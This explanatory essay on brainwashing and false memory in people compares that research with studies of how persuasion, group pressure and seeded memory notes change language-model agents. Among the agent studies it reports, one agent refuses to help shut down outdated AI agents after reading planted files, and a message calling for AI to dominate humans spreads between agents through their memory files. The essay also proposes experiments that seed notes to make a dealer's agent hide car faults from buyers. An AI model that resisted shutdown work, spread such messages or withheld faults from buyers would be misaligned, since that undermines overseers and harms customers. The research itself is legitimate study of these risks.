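An experimenter has more control over an agent's stored memories than any captor had over a prisoner's. If an agent's notes record an event that makes it distrust a source, the experimenter can delete the record. The agent also has no equivalent of a released prisoner's return to old magazines and friends unless the experimenter provides one. But editing the notes doesn't change the agent's weights or any values it learned in training, and in that respect it resembles a prisoner whose character formed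 long before the arrest. The prisoners' histories suggest testing both seeded memories that fit a model's existing values and ones that conflict with them, since thought reform had its most lasting effects on people who already leaned towards what it taught.

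## Did drug experiments and religious recruitment show that minds can be remade?

Neither the drug experiments nor religious recruitment showed that minds can be remade. In the 1950s and 1960s, a Montreal psychiatrist, partly funded by the CIA, erased large parts of patients' memories and tried to give them new habits of thought through tape-recorded messages. There was little evidence that patients formed the new habits. In the 1970s, the Unification Church turned some young strangers into full-time missionaries within weeks, but about nine in ten people who attended its workshops never joined, and around half of those who did had left within two years.

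### Erasing and rewriting in Montreal

After the false confessions of the Korean War, the CIA looked for its own ways to control behaviour through MKUltra, a secret programme that funded research on drugs, hypnosis and other techniques. Bromley (2005), in *Brainwashing (Debate)*, reports that the agency's experiments destabilised people but did not implant new attitudes or values. Bromley is a critic of the idea of brainwashing, and the record is incomplete because the CIA ordered the programme's files destroyed in 1973.

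The Montreal work is much better documented. Ewen Cameron, who ran the Allan Memorial Institute there, thought that mental illness came from wrong responses the brain had learned through repetition. Cooper (1986), in *Opinion of George Cooper, Q.C., Regarding Canadian Government Funding*, compares this theory to an old telephone switchboard with its wires in the wrong holes. Cameron's "depatterning" pulled out all the wires, and "repatterning" was meant to plug them into the right ones. In its fullest form, the treatment had five steps:

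1. Drugs kept the patient asleep for days.
2. Staff gave the sleeping patient electric shocks twice a day, up to 60 in all. An ordinary course at the time was about 12 over two or three weeks.
3. The patient stopped knowing where they were, and then stopped feeling that they ought to know. Some forgot whether they were married, lost a second language or could no longer feed themselves.
4. Staff held the patient in this state for about a week, then gradually reduced the shocks.
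5. In "psychic driving", the patient listened to repeated messages for up to 16 hours a day, through headphones or a speaker in the pillow. About ten days of criticism came first, then about ten days of encouragement.

Cameron used the tapes mainly on patients with long-standing neuroses. Patients with schizophrenia instead spent weeks relearning ordinary life with the hospital staff.

The messages usually came from interviews with the patient. One woman heard that she had never got along with her mother, and later that she wanted other people to like her. She also heard, "You are trying to give up manipulating people by your complaints." Cameron hoped to instil confidence and easier relationships, which the patients probably wanted already.

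Cooper says a patient might hear the messages up to half a million times. At 16 hours a day for 20 days, that would be one message every 2.3 seconds, so the figure must either count very short phrases or be too high. Even a tenth of it would be far more repetition than in any of the experiments on the illusory truth effect.

The CIA gave Cameron's institute about $85,000 between 1957 and 1962, through the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology. Cameron had already been using these techniques and publishing on them for years. According to an internal CIA document, he was not to learn of the government's interest, but a lawyer for nine former patients who sued the agency claimed that a CIA representative had told Cameron. Cooper thinks it quite unlikely that the CIA controlled the work.

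### What the patients lost and what they gained

Cameron reported good results, which his former colleague Cleghorn reviews in *The McGill Experience of Robert A. Cleghorn, MD* (1990). In one series of patients with schizophrenia, 10% of those who had undergone depatterning returned to hospital, compared with 31% of those who hadn't. Among 18 neurotic patients who heard repeated messages as outpatients, Cameron judged 44% recovered and 39% improved. But these results were largely one enthusiastic doctor's impressions. The treated patients also got months of close attention from staff, which can make people feel better whatever the treatment.

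Cleghorn succeeded Cameron in 1964 and ordered a follow-up, which Schwartzman and Termansen published in 1967. According to the follow-up, as quoted by Cooper, patients who had received the intensive shocks "cannot be distinguished" from those given other treatments, either in how many recovered or in their current condition. Cleghorn adds that the method had no advantage over chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic drug, or similar drugs used alone. The follow-up also listed physical complications and patients' anxiety about "real or imagined memory difficulty" as drawbacks of the shocks. Cleghorn ended depatterning because of these findings.

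The words "real or imagined" leave it unclear how much of the memory loss was permanent. Nobody doubted that patients had memory loss straight after treatment, and Cameron himself called it the most serious side effect. He believed that they recovered their memories of ordinary life but not those of their illness. They had to rely on what others told them about the missing period, and they used this to build what Cameron called a "scaffolding" of memories. Their position was rather like that of an agent reading its notes, though Cameron meant to give them a true account.

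The follow-up tested whether patients got better after the shocks. It didn't test whether the tapes had changed what they wanted, so it doesn't support Cameron's claims about the tapes or prove that the tapes did nothing. Cameron reported an effect that continued after the playback stopped, which he called a "dynamic implant", but according to Cleghorn he never analysed it in depth. Cameron also observed that new traits helped patients at home if their relatives accepted those traits, and that the old symptoms came back if the relatives didn't, which fits the research on released prisoners.

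Cooper and Cleghorn both had reasons to judge the treatment gently. Cooper was advising the Canadian government on its own liability, and interviewed officials and doctors but no patients. Cleghorn had worked under Cameron for years. This makes their agreement that the treatment failed more convincing. Cleghorn called the treatment "therapy gone wild with scant criteria" and told Cooper that this was an overstatement, but published the phrase four years later.

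### Nine in ten went home

Unification Church recruiters approached young people in the street and invited them first to a meal or a lecture, then to a workshop lasting a weekend or more. The church used no shocks or locked doors. The Spectator (1984) describes guests who were never left alone and who received constant compliments. In Liverpool, someone told the British sociologist Eileen Barker that she had a beautiful nose.

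Public alarm about such groups grew after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder at Jonestown in Guyana. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, describes a survey in Washington two months later that included a made-up cult. One person in ten claimed to have heard of it, and over a quarter had an unfavourable opinion.

Two studies tracked people who came to the church's workshops. In *Psychological induction into the large-group*, Galanter (1980) tested people at several points in a 21-day sequence of workshops. Barker followed more than 1,000 people in Britain, and Lalich's *On the Brainwashing Controversy* breaks down her results. Reports of the last figure in that breakdown vary between 4 and 5%.

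| Out of every 100 people at a first workshop | Galanter | Barker |
|---|---|---|
| Went on to the next stage | 29 | About 33 |
| Joined, or said they would | 9 | About 10 |
| Were full-time members two years later | No figure | 4 or 5 |

The first two steps are remarkably similar in the two studies, with about three in ten people continuing each time. Taking 5 as the last number in Barker's study, the steps multiply to

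$$\frac{33}{100} \times \frac{10}{33} \times \frac{5}{10} = \frac{5}{100}$$

The church's success rate therefore depends on who is counted. It is 5% among everyone who came, 15% among those who took the second course, and 50% among those who said they would join. Someone who interviewed only long-standing members would find that all had converted.

A funnel like this can look like persuasion even if the workshop changes nobody's mind. Suppose 100 guests arrive, and 30 of them rate the church's teachings at 7 out of 10 while the other 70 rate them at 3. If the 70 go home after the weekend and the 30 stay, with everyone's ratings unchanged, the average among the guests present rises from 4.2 to 7.

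Galanter's results suggest that some selection of this kind took place. People who continued after the first two days felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than people who left. The weekend may have persuaded them, or the workshop may have kept those who had liked the church from the start. At the last step, people who joined held the same beliefs as those who dropped out late and felt just as close to the group, but they had weaker personal ties outside it. So how much people believed didn't determine who joined at the end, and their outside ties seem to have mattered more.

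Barker concluded that mind control could hardly explain membership when so many people left. Lalich draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. The church met strangers in the street, and within two or three weeks a tenth of those who came to an event had committed to full-time work as missionaries and fund-raisers. Lalich compares this with the evangelist Billy Graham's crusades, where she says 2 to 5% of people made "a decision for Christ" and fewer than 1% were permanently converted.

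Lalich is right that 10% is a lot for such a drastic step. But a crusade was a mass meeting, whereas the church's guests had agreed to spend a whole weekend with the group, so they may already have been more interested. A high rate of joining could come from skilled persuasion or from the selection of receptive guests. To separate the two, a researcher would have had to turn away some willing guests at random and see how many joined a similar group anyway. If none did, the workshops would account for all of the 5% who stayed; otherwise, their effect would be smaller.

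### The fight over "brainwashing"

The American psychologist Margaret Singer argued that groups like the Unification Church changed people through systematic manipulation. Bromley summarises her account as six conditions. The group hides its plan to change the recruit, controls the recruit's surroundings and information, and creates fear and dependence. It also removes old attitudes and behaviour, instils new ones, and supplies a closed system of logic for interpreting everything else. Removing old attitudes and instilling new ones are results rather than methods, so showing that a group did either requires separate evidence that people changed.

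There was good evidence for the first condition, at least in California. Galanter later reported that about half of the church's new members in the early 1970s had joined through deception. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984), the anthropologist Galanti describes joining a three-day workshop in northern California under an assumed identity. Galanti had expected brainwashing and didn't find it, but was struck by how strongly the group's subtler pressures affected even a sceptical observer.

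The evidence that recruits had lost control of their choices was weaker. Barker objects that supporters of the theory rarely studied current members and relied mainly on people who had left, particularly those who had undergone "deprogramming". Deprogrammers kidnapped members and held them until they renounced the group. Members who left this way condemned the group much more harshly than those who left on their own. Their accounts may have been accurate, but they came from a small, unusual subset of former members who had since been strongly pressured to turn against the group.

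Bromley reports that deprogramming worked fairly well, especially on recent recruits who had few strong ties to the group. Galanter found a similar pattern in joining, so personal ties seem to have affected both who joined and who could be talked into leaving.

The dispute then moved to professional bodies and the courts. In 1983 the American Psychological Association set up a task force under Singer on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. The association's board on social and ethical responsibility rejected the task force's report in 1987, and critics often cite this as a verdict against the theory. Lalich, who wrote a book with Singer, phoned the association and was told that it had never taken a position and had rejected the report as unclear. On either account, the association withheld its support without finding the theory false.

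In *U.S. v. Fishman* (1990), a man charged with fraud blamed his conduct on the Church of Scientology's influence. The judge refused to admit testimony about mind control because it lacked scientific standing. The psychologist Dick Anthony did much to persuade courts to exclude Singer's testimony in several such cases. But in 1988, California's Supreme Court had allowed claims of brainwashing where a group had flagrantly deceived its recruits.

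Robbins, Anthony's frequent co-author, makes a broader criticism in *Constructing Cultist "Mind Control"*. He argues that talk of coercive persuasion disguised a conflict of interests in which the new movements threatened existing norms and institutions. That may explain why so many people wanted to believe in brainwashing, but it doesn't settle whether the groups manipulated their recruits, since an accusation can be true even if the accuser has a motive for making it.

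### Joining and staying

In two articles in 1997 and 1998, the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki tried to save the concept of brainwashing by narrowing it. He argued that brainwashing better explains how groups keep members than how they recruit them. It may work on only a few people, who may have joined and taken part willingly.

Suppose a woman joins such a group at 22 because she likes the people. By 27 she has given it her savings, lost touch with her old friends and come to believe that leaving would ruin her spiritually. She may now like the group less than she did at first but stay because leaving has become so hard. An outsider who saw her stay for five years might assume that her convictions had grown stronger.

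This version avoids the main objection to Singer's account, because people who leave after a weekend have not yet built up anything they would lose by leaving. But about half of Barker's joiners left within two years, so many members can't have had very much to lose. The account is also hard to refute if it applies to only a few people, since almost any rate of leaving would be consistent with it. A fair test would measure how much members stood to lose and check whether, among those equally happy with the group, members with more to lose were more likely to stay.

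### From prison cells to social media

In *The Instability of Truth*, the historian of science Rebecca Lemov (2025) revives a much wider version of the idea. She argues that brainwashing is common, can happen to anyone, and is hard to notice because it "erases itself". In an interview with Harvard's news office, she says it works mainly on emotions and exploits unresolved trauma, so intelligence offers no protection.

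Lemov's account fits the prisoners who broke down weeping before they began to adopt their cellmates' outlook. People who have been through re-education also describe how their captors or recruiters used guilt left over from childhood. However, these are memories of a conversion, and Barker notes that such accounts become more selective over time. Cameron's patients are hard to reconcile with any simple version of the theory. They went through extreme distress and disorientation and then heard messages repeated a huge number of times, but there is no good evidence that they ended up with new values. Trauma may make people easier to influence, but it doesn't seem to be enough to change their values.

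Lemov extends the account to social media, cryptocurrency culture and AI companions, arguing that they resemble older forms of brainwashing in two ways. Endless alarming posts disorient people through a series of shocks, and a personalised feed limits what they see, much as a group cell did. Lemov adds that software can now also tailor its messages to one person's psychological make-up, and calls the result "hyper-persuasion".

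These similarities are reasons to investigate, but we can't infer from them how many users change their values or for how long. A user can also put the phone down and talk to someone else, which a prisoner in a group cell could not do. The agreeable chatbot in Chan's experiment distorted witnesses' memories, but the experiment didn't measure their values.

### What would count as remaking an agent?

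Cameron found it much easier to disrupt a mind than to direct it. Part of the reason may be that electric shocks can't remove one habit of thought and leave the rest alone. Memory seeding doesn't have this limitation, since an experimenter can change a single line. The Montreal results are therefore weak evidence that directed change will fail in agents. They are more useful as a warning against mistaking damage for a change of values. If the used-car dealer's agent mentions fewer faults after seeding but also quotes wrong prices and mixes up its customers, the seeding has probably just made its notes confusing. A directed change is more likely if the agent leaves out the faults but its replies are otherwise accurate.

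The workshop figures point to a different mistake, which is calculating a success rate from only some of the cases. Suppose an experimenter plants the gearbox note and sends the agent 100 letters about faulty cars. The search step retrieves the note for 60 of them, the agent's written reasoning mentions it in 20, and 12 of those 20 replies leave out the fault. All the other replies mention the fault. The agent therefore left out the fault in 60% of the cases where its reasoning mentioned the note, 20% of the cases where the note was retrieved, and 12% of all cases. Only the 12% figure measures how often buyers would get no warning, and even that overstates the note's effect if the agent would have left out some of the same faults without the note.

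## What does sustained persuasion or group pressure do to an agent?

Sustained persuasion and group pressure change many of a language model's answers while the argument is still in its context. Results vary widely once the conversation is over and only a record of it remains. In one experiment, GPT-5 returned to nearly all of its original answers, while a small open model gave up more of its original answers than it had during the conversation. Most studies don't test models after the conversation ends, so they can't show whether a model was converted or only complied.

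### Which coercive methods can an experimenter copy?

| Method | What an experimenter can do to an agent | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Control of information | Choose every line the agent reads | Fully, apart from what the weights already hold |
| Isolation from other views | Leave out dissenting sources and agents | Fully as a limit on information, but loneliness has no known counterpart |
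| Repeated argument | Have a person or a model argue for many rounds | Fully |
| Group agreement | Invent other participants' answers, or run real agents that agree | Fully as evidence, but only in imitation as social pressure |
| Confession | Ask the agent to state and explain the new view | In imitation |
| Reward | Offer praise or promise a benefit | In imitation |
| Threat | Write that refusal will lead to deletion | In imitation |
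| Relief from hunger or pain | Nothing | No counterpart |

Like the prisoners Schein studied, an agent can't leave unless its software lets it end the session. Unlike a captor, an experimenter can also try versions of an argument on a hundred copies of an agent, then use the most effective one on a fresh copy.

Rewards and threats are harder to reproduce in an agent. A cigarette or a night's sleep relieved a prisoner's real misery, but a bonus promised to an agent is only more text. The agent may still respond to the promise, perhaps because its training text describes many people who do. Developers can also reward a model by adjusting its weights, but that trains the model rather than testing its memory.

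Researchers have also imitated confession. *Persuasion Propagation* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) had agents say whether they agreed with a new position, restate it in their own words and name one consideration they would apply if the topic came up again. Like anything an agent writes, this statement can affect the agent later only if the text is kept.

### Ten rounds of argument

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, researchers asked a model the same question before and after an activity. They measured its stated belief by having it choose between a supporting and an opposing statement. To measure its behaviour, they asked what it would do or gave it a task with a choice of tools, and another model judged which side the action favoured. Stated belief and behaviour can differ, as when someone who says they support veganism books a restaurant that isn't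 vegan.

In debates, two models argued opposite sides. In persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to win over another with a set technique, such as presenting relevant facts. Both activities used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would carry out and the other would refuse on safety grounds. For the other two activities, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched the same subjects online, and the questions came from a political survey. The table shows the percentage of answers or actions that changed:

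| Activity | GPT-5: belief | GPT-5: behaviour | Claude 4 Sonnet: belief | Claude 4 Sonnet: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| Persuasion with facts | 72.7 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Reading | 13.5 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| Research | 1.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.9 |

Facts changed GPT-5's stated beliefs most often, and the other four techniques each changed 61 to 66% of them. Persuasion and reading were tested on different questions, so the table can't show that persuasion is five times as powerful. The researchers also picked safety requests on which models disagreed, and answers to those may be easier to reverse than most. GPT-5 probably became more cautious in some cases, because Claude often refused these requests and was then more likely to convince the other model that they could do harm.

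Doing research may have had less effect than reading because the research agents kept only short excerpts and summaries. The researchers also hid up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each survey question before two models read the texts. This didn't consistently reduce the shift, which suggests that a text's general slant matters more than its arguments on a particular issue. If so, a memory store full of slanted notes could shift an agent's views on issues the notes never mention.

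Stated beliefs changed early in the ten rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. The choice of technique affected stated beliefs but had no measurable effect on behaviour. An experimenter who stopped after two rounds, or who asked only for opinions, would therefore miss part of the effect.

### What does a changed answer measure?

GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers. This percentage counts how often the model switched sides, regardless of how far it moved. Suppose two agents rate ten statements from 0 to 100. The first moves from 45 to 55 on seven of them, so it switches sides on 70% but moves only 7 points on average across all ten. The second moves from 10 to 90 on three of them, so it switches sides on only 30% but moves 24 points on average.

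After persuasion with facts, GPT-5's ratings of this kind moved an average of 29.4 points out of 100 away from its original side. That is a substantial shift, but many of the switches must have been well short of a complete reversal.

Models also change some answers when nobody is trying to persuade them, so the raw percentage of changed answers includes changes that persuasion didn't cause. Jeong and colleagues measured how often an agent's stance changed and stayed changed through eight unrelated questions and answers. For the small model GPT-4.1 nano, this happened in 69% of trials with an appeal to authority and 52% with no persuasive tactic. For Llama 3.1 8B, it happened in 66 to 81% of trials with a tactic and 87% without one.

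Changed behaviour isn't proof of a changed belief either. Jeong and colleagues gave agents an unrelated web research task after the conversation. Agents that had read a persuasive argument took 56% longer on the task than agents that had read neutral text. But web activity rose whether or not the argument had changed the agent's stance, and agents that had read nothing extra were also slower than the neutral group. The persuasive text affected how the agents worked, but apparently not by changing their beliefs.

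### Do newer models hold out better?

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model judged, for example, whether a text was toxic or whether an AI had written it, and the researchers then challenged its verdict. Trivial changes, such as asking again or reordering the arguments, altered 2 to 9% of verdicts. Scripted challenges altered 25 to 71%, and a persuader model that adapted its arguments to the conversation altered 62 to 91%, depending on the task.

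These rates are high partly because the researchers chose cases on which models were likely to be unsure. But where the right answer was known, far more of the changes moved the verdict away from it than towards it.

The study also shows that adapting the pressure works better over many turns than repeating it. Mild doubt, a counterargument and an appeal to expert authority each had almost no further effect after the second turn. A false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed with the model was the most effective tactic at first, but its effect levelled off at about the fourth turn. Only the adaptive persuader continued to change more verdicts through all ten turns. Prisoners' cellmates adapted their pressure in a similar way.

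Weaker models often give in at once. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to talk six older models out of correct yes-or-no answers over four turns. In Llama 3.2 3B, 82.5% of the changed answers came at the first turn. Larger models weren't always more resistant. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 resisted better than the 72-billion-parameter version.

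After each turn, Huang and colleagues asked the question again separately and left that question and its answer out of the conversation history. This detects when a model rejects an argument in words but changes its answer. It doesn't rule out compliance, though, because the persuasive messages were still in the context when the model answered.

Asking models to state how confident they were lowered their average resistance in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject, although reflecting on an attitude can strengthen it in people. An experimenter who asks an agent for its confidence after every round may be adding to the pressure. A plain instruction to keep correct answers raised GPT-4o mini's resistance from 60 to 95%, but did little for the smaller Qwen model.

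It also matters whether the person objecting offers an alternative answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested objections and alternative answers separately, using short factual questions put to small open models. Supplying the right answer often corrected a wrong one, with or without the words "you are wrong", while asking again or agreeing with the model almost never did. Supplying a plausible wrong answer led the models to abandon many correct ones. Saying only "I think that's wrong" made answers unstable without pushing them in any direction.

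### When everyone else agrees

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another line, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors on about 32% of these trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). The right answer was obvious, so most of those who conformed were probably giving in to the group rather than learning from it.

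Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, adapted the design for six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They had each model fill a gap in a sentence 100 times to see which words it used most often. One sentence was about a surgeon who stayed ____ through the chaos of an emergency room. If a model usually wrote "calm" and sometimes "composed", the researchers then offered it both words and two fillers, and said that up to ten other participants had all chosen "composed".

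With ten invented participants, models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often if they sometimes used it themselves. The increase was 30 points for a near-synonym of their favourite word that they had never used, 24 points for a word that partly shared the favourite's meaning, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. Adding participants beyond five made little difference.

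Psychologists distinguish informational influence, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative influence, in which people conform to fit in. Several words can fill a gap in a sentence well, so following the group may be a sensible use of evidence. The zero for distant words suggests that these models weren't agreeing just to fit in, as many of Asch's participants seem to have done.

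Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a few agents could move a model far from its starting position through a series of small, plausible steps. They didn't test this, but it resembles how prisoners came to see an innocent letter as espionage over several rewritten confessions. A memory-seeding study could compare one extreme entry with a chain of entries that each go slightly further than the last.

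### What remains when the group has gone?

Two studies borrow the name "Mandela effect", after the many people who wrongly remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, gave 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then again after a group of agents had argued for a wrong answer. In another condition, the model answered in a new conversation that contained only a summary of the group's discussion. The measure was the share of originally correct answers that the model lost:

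$$\sigma = \frac{\text{right alone and wrong afterwards}}{\text{right alone}}$$

A model that got 80 questions right alone and then missed 20 of those would have a rate of 25%. The results for a group without assigned roles show how much models differ:

| Model | Lost with the discussion in view | Lost with only the summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 49% |
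| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% |

GPT-5 seems mostly to have complied, because it returned to its correct answers once the discussion was removed, even though a summary of it remained. Llama's answers got worse, perhaps because the summary kept the group's conclusion without the details that might have raised doubts.

Xu and colleagues give more emphasis to a group whose members played scripted parts, such as an expert and a doubter who is eventually persuaded. They report that GPT-5 lost only 1.67% of its correct answers when it was later given a summary of that discussion, but also that it got 39.3% of all questions wrong in that condition, compared with 17.6% when it answered alone. If those error rates are right, it lost at least 26% of its correct answers, and the 1.67% figure is wrong.

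*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked a false claim in a network of six agents. One agent promoted the claim, and the other five judged it for themselves over ten rounds. All six could exchange messages, keep private memories and search a small simulated web, where agents that accepted the claim published articles supporting it.

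Models asked on their own accepted 0 to 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds in the network, they accepted 33.7 to 96.0%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. Averaged over the three network layouts, the rate was 50% for GPT-5.5, 40% for Claude Opus 5 and 35% for Claude Sonnet 5. The claims concerned invented things, so the agents had little knowledge to check them against, and believing several articles that agree isn't foolish. But four Qwen models also accepted 82% of the claims the researchers had classed as impossible.

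In a further test with two small models, the promoter stopped after round five. By round ten, acceptance had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. This shows that acceptance no longer depended on the promoter, but because the other agents still had their memories, the articles and one another, it doesn't show that any single agent would have kept believing the claim alone.

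Unlike released prisoners, these agents had no outside source to correct them. When the researchers sent every agent a correction, acceptance of the claim was 27.8%, compared with 84.4% without one. Putting articles that refuted the claim on the simulated web was less effective, with acceptance at 57.1%. A general reminder to think independently, given from the start, only lowered acceptance to 79.7%.

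### Ideas that agents pass on

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that lead an agent to spread them to other agents. To create messages carrying such ideas, they had a model produce variants and kept those that spread best. In one setting, an agent with such a message in its instructions joined five others on a programming project. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if, at the end, its memory file clearly promoted the idea.

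A harmless devotion to whales spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents stopped coding and began planning software to translate whale sounds. A message calling for AI to dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

The other setting comes closer to a test of conversion. Agents met in pairs, and the software wiped their contexts after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in files. The researchers then asked a newly started agent questions designed to reveal the idea. When asked for help shutting down some outdated AI agents, one agent replied, "I'm not the right mind to advise you on this," and explained that it had just read files about agents treating one another as having inherent worth.

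Agents that stored the message in the file that loads into their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of later meetings. Agents that stored it in other files passed it on in only 17%, mostly because they never brought it up in the rest. Agents may treat the message as an order when it is in the instruction file and as background when it is elsewhere, so part of what looks like conviction could be obedience to that file.

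Ideas also changed as agents passed them on. A message about the rights of AI systems lost its claims about rights and became an invitation to treat the next agent as real. One about American dominance became a remark about depending on Linux. Messages with instructions to copy them word for word changed much less.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to clean up their files. Agents with work to do also spread the ideas less, often because they got distracted. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

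### Was it compliance or conversion?

The observation that would separate compliance from conversion is how the agent answers in a fresh session, with and without the stored record. Suppose someone spends ten rounds persuading the used-car dealer's agent that buyers are happier not hearing about faults. By the end, it mentions the fault in 40% of test letters, down from 94%, and it has saved a note about the conversation. The experimenter then opens fresh sessions, half with the note and half without it:

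| Mentions the fault with the note | Mentions the fault without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 94% | The agent complied, and the effect ended with the conversation |
| 50% | 94% | The note carries the change |
| 50% | 50% | Something else carries it too, such as another note or further training |

When the weights are fixed, sessions without the note only check for leftover effects, while sessions with it show whether the change outlasted the pressure. Tran's results show how a belief held in the weights compares. One model repeated 81 wrong answers when asked again, and starting a fresh chat then corrected none of them.

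Xu and colleagues come closest to running the whole test, because they had each model answer alone and later with only the summary. Their results for GPT-5 are close to the first row of the table, and their results for Llama 3.1 8B are close to the second.

A result in the second row is as close to conversion as an agent with fixed weights can come, but it could still be compliance with the note. One way to check is to compare a note that gives an order, such as "The dealer wants faults left out", with one that expresses a view, such as "I think buyers are happier not knowing". If both versions make the agent less candid about faults, but only the second also makes it less open about its own mistakes, the persuasion has affected more than a rule about cars.

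## Which findings depend on the human body?

Sleep loss, stress hormones and the chemistry of recall affect people through their bodies, which AI agents don't have. But some of these effects work through a problem that software can also have, such as a poor record of an event. A finding depends on the body if it comes from the tissue that does the remembering rather than from the function that tissue performs.

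One experiment on sleep shows that body chemistry can affect false memory. *Sleep Loss Produces False Memories* (Diekelmann, Landolt and colleagues, 2008) found that people who had stayed up all night falsely recognised more of the words missing from lists like the one that leaves out "sleep". Caffeine before the test reduced these errors. Caffeine blocks the brain's receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up while people are awake, and an agent has no such receptors. But people who remember a scene badly may be easier to mislead whatever the cause, and the same could be true of an agent with an incomplete log.

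### A night without sleep

Sleep loss seems to matter most when it comes before the event. In *Sleep Deprivation and False Memories of Event Details*, Frenda, Patihis and colleagues (2014) kept some of 103 students awake all night in a laboratory and let the others sleep. Some students saw photographs of two crimes in the evening, and the rest saw them the next morning. All then read accounts with six wrong details and took a memory test. The researchers counted a false memory only if a student chose a wrong detail and also said it had been in the photographs.

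Among students who saw the photographs in the morning, after the night, those who had stayed awake had more false memories than those who had slept, by 0.56 standard deviations. Among those who saw them the evening before, a sleepless night made no reliable difference. Tiredness may therefore have weakened the original memory rather than making students more gullible later, though the morning result only just reached statistical significance. Newbury, Crowley and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, found a similar pattern for memory in general. Across many studies, losing a night's sleep before learning reduced later memory by 0.62 standard deviations, and losing it afterwards reduced it by 0.28, though there were signs that some weak results had gone unpublished.

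It is less clear whether tired people remember planted details as things they saw. Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, found that young adults chose planted details much more often after a sleepless night, by 0.99 standard deviations. But when the team counted only details that people said they had seen in the photographs, the difference was no longer reliable. Frenda's team found a reliable difference on this stricter count, but only a trend when they counted all the planted details people chose.

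Some of the extra errors may be hasty answers. Frenda's team asked 193 students whether they had seen video of the plane crash in Pennsylvania on 11 September 2001, which nobody filmed. On a questionnaire, 54% of those who had slept five hours or less said yes, compared with 33% of the others. When an interviewer asked again in person, the figures were 21% and 20%.

Kloft, Otgaar and colleagues (2023), in *False Memories in the Field*, had visitors to a Dutch music festival watch a bar fight in virtual reality. Those who had slept less were more likely to accept false choices in questions, such as whether a woman without a glass was holding red or white wine. They also said yes more often to neutral questions about things that weren't there. But they were no more likely to accept an invented event at the festival, such as a visit to a free beer tent. Overall, 13% of visitors came to believe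 the invented event had happened, and 6% came to remember it.

### Signing after a sleepless night

The effect of sleep loss on false confessions is larger. *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2016) adapted Kassin and Kiechel's forbidden-key experiment. The researchers repeatedly warned 88 students that pressing Escape could erase study data. About a week after the first session, half the students slept in the laboratory and half stayed awake. In the morning, each student read a statement that falsely said they had pressed the key in the first session, and the researchers asked them to sign it. If a student refused, the researchers immediately asked again.

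| Signed the false statement | Rested | Awake all night |
|---|---|---|
| At the first request | 8 of 44 (18%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| By the second request | 17 of 44 (39%) | 30 of 44 (68%) |

The odds of signing at the first request were higher for sleepless students by a factor of

$$\frac{22/22}{8/36} = 4.5$$

though in terms of simple rates they were 2.8 times as likely to sign. The effect was stronger in students who had given quick, wrong answers to puzzles. One puzzle says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

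The study measured signatures, so it can't show how many students believed they had pressed the key. Krizan and Curran (2024), in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, suggest that a tired suspect may comply to get some rest, or may become confused enough to accept the accusation. They describe the experimental evidence on confessions as preliminary.

An agent doesn't need rest, so it has no wish to end an interrogation and sleep. But an experimenter can repeat a request to an agent as easily as to a student. A second request raised the share of rested students who complied from 18 to 39%, which closed about two-thirds of the gap with sleepless students who were asked once.

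### Does stress make people easier to mislead?

Experiments on stress and suggestion point in different directions. Sharma, Wade and Jobson (2022), in *A systematic review of the relationship between emotion and susceptibility to misinformation*, found five studies that measured cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress:

| Comparison | Who accepted more wrong details? |
|---|---|
| People stressed shortly before reading the wrong details, and unstressed people | Unstressed people |
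| Stressed people with high and low anxiety | Those with low anxiety |
| Stressed people whose cortisol rose, stressed people whose cortisol didn't, and unstressed people | Those whose cortisol rose, and unstressed people |
| Stressed and unstressed people | No difference |
| People whose cortisol did and didn't rise during a traumatic film | Those whose cortisol rose, but not a week later |

Sharma and colleagues count the top three rows as evidence that stress protects people, but only the top row shows stressed people as a whole doing better than unstressed ones. That result comes from *Stress reduces the incorporation of misinformation into an established memory*, in which participants were stressed after the event and before the misinformation. The stress may have interfered with storing the wrong details. The review's findings on anxiety are also mixed, with three studies finding less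 susceptibility and four finding more.

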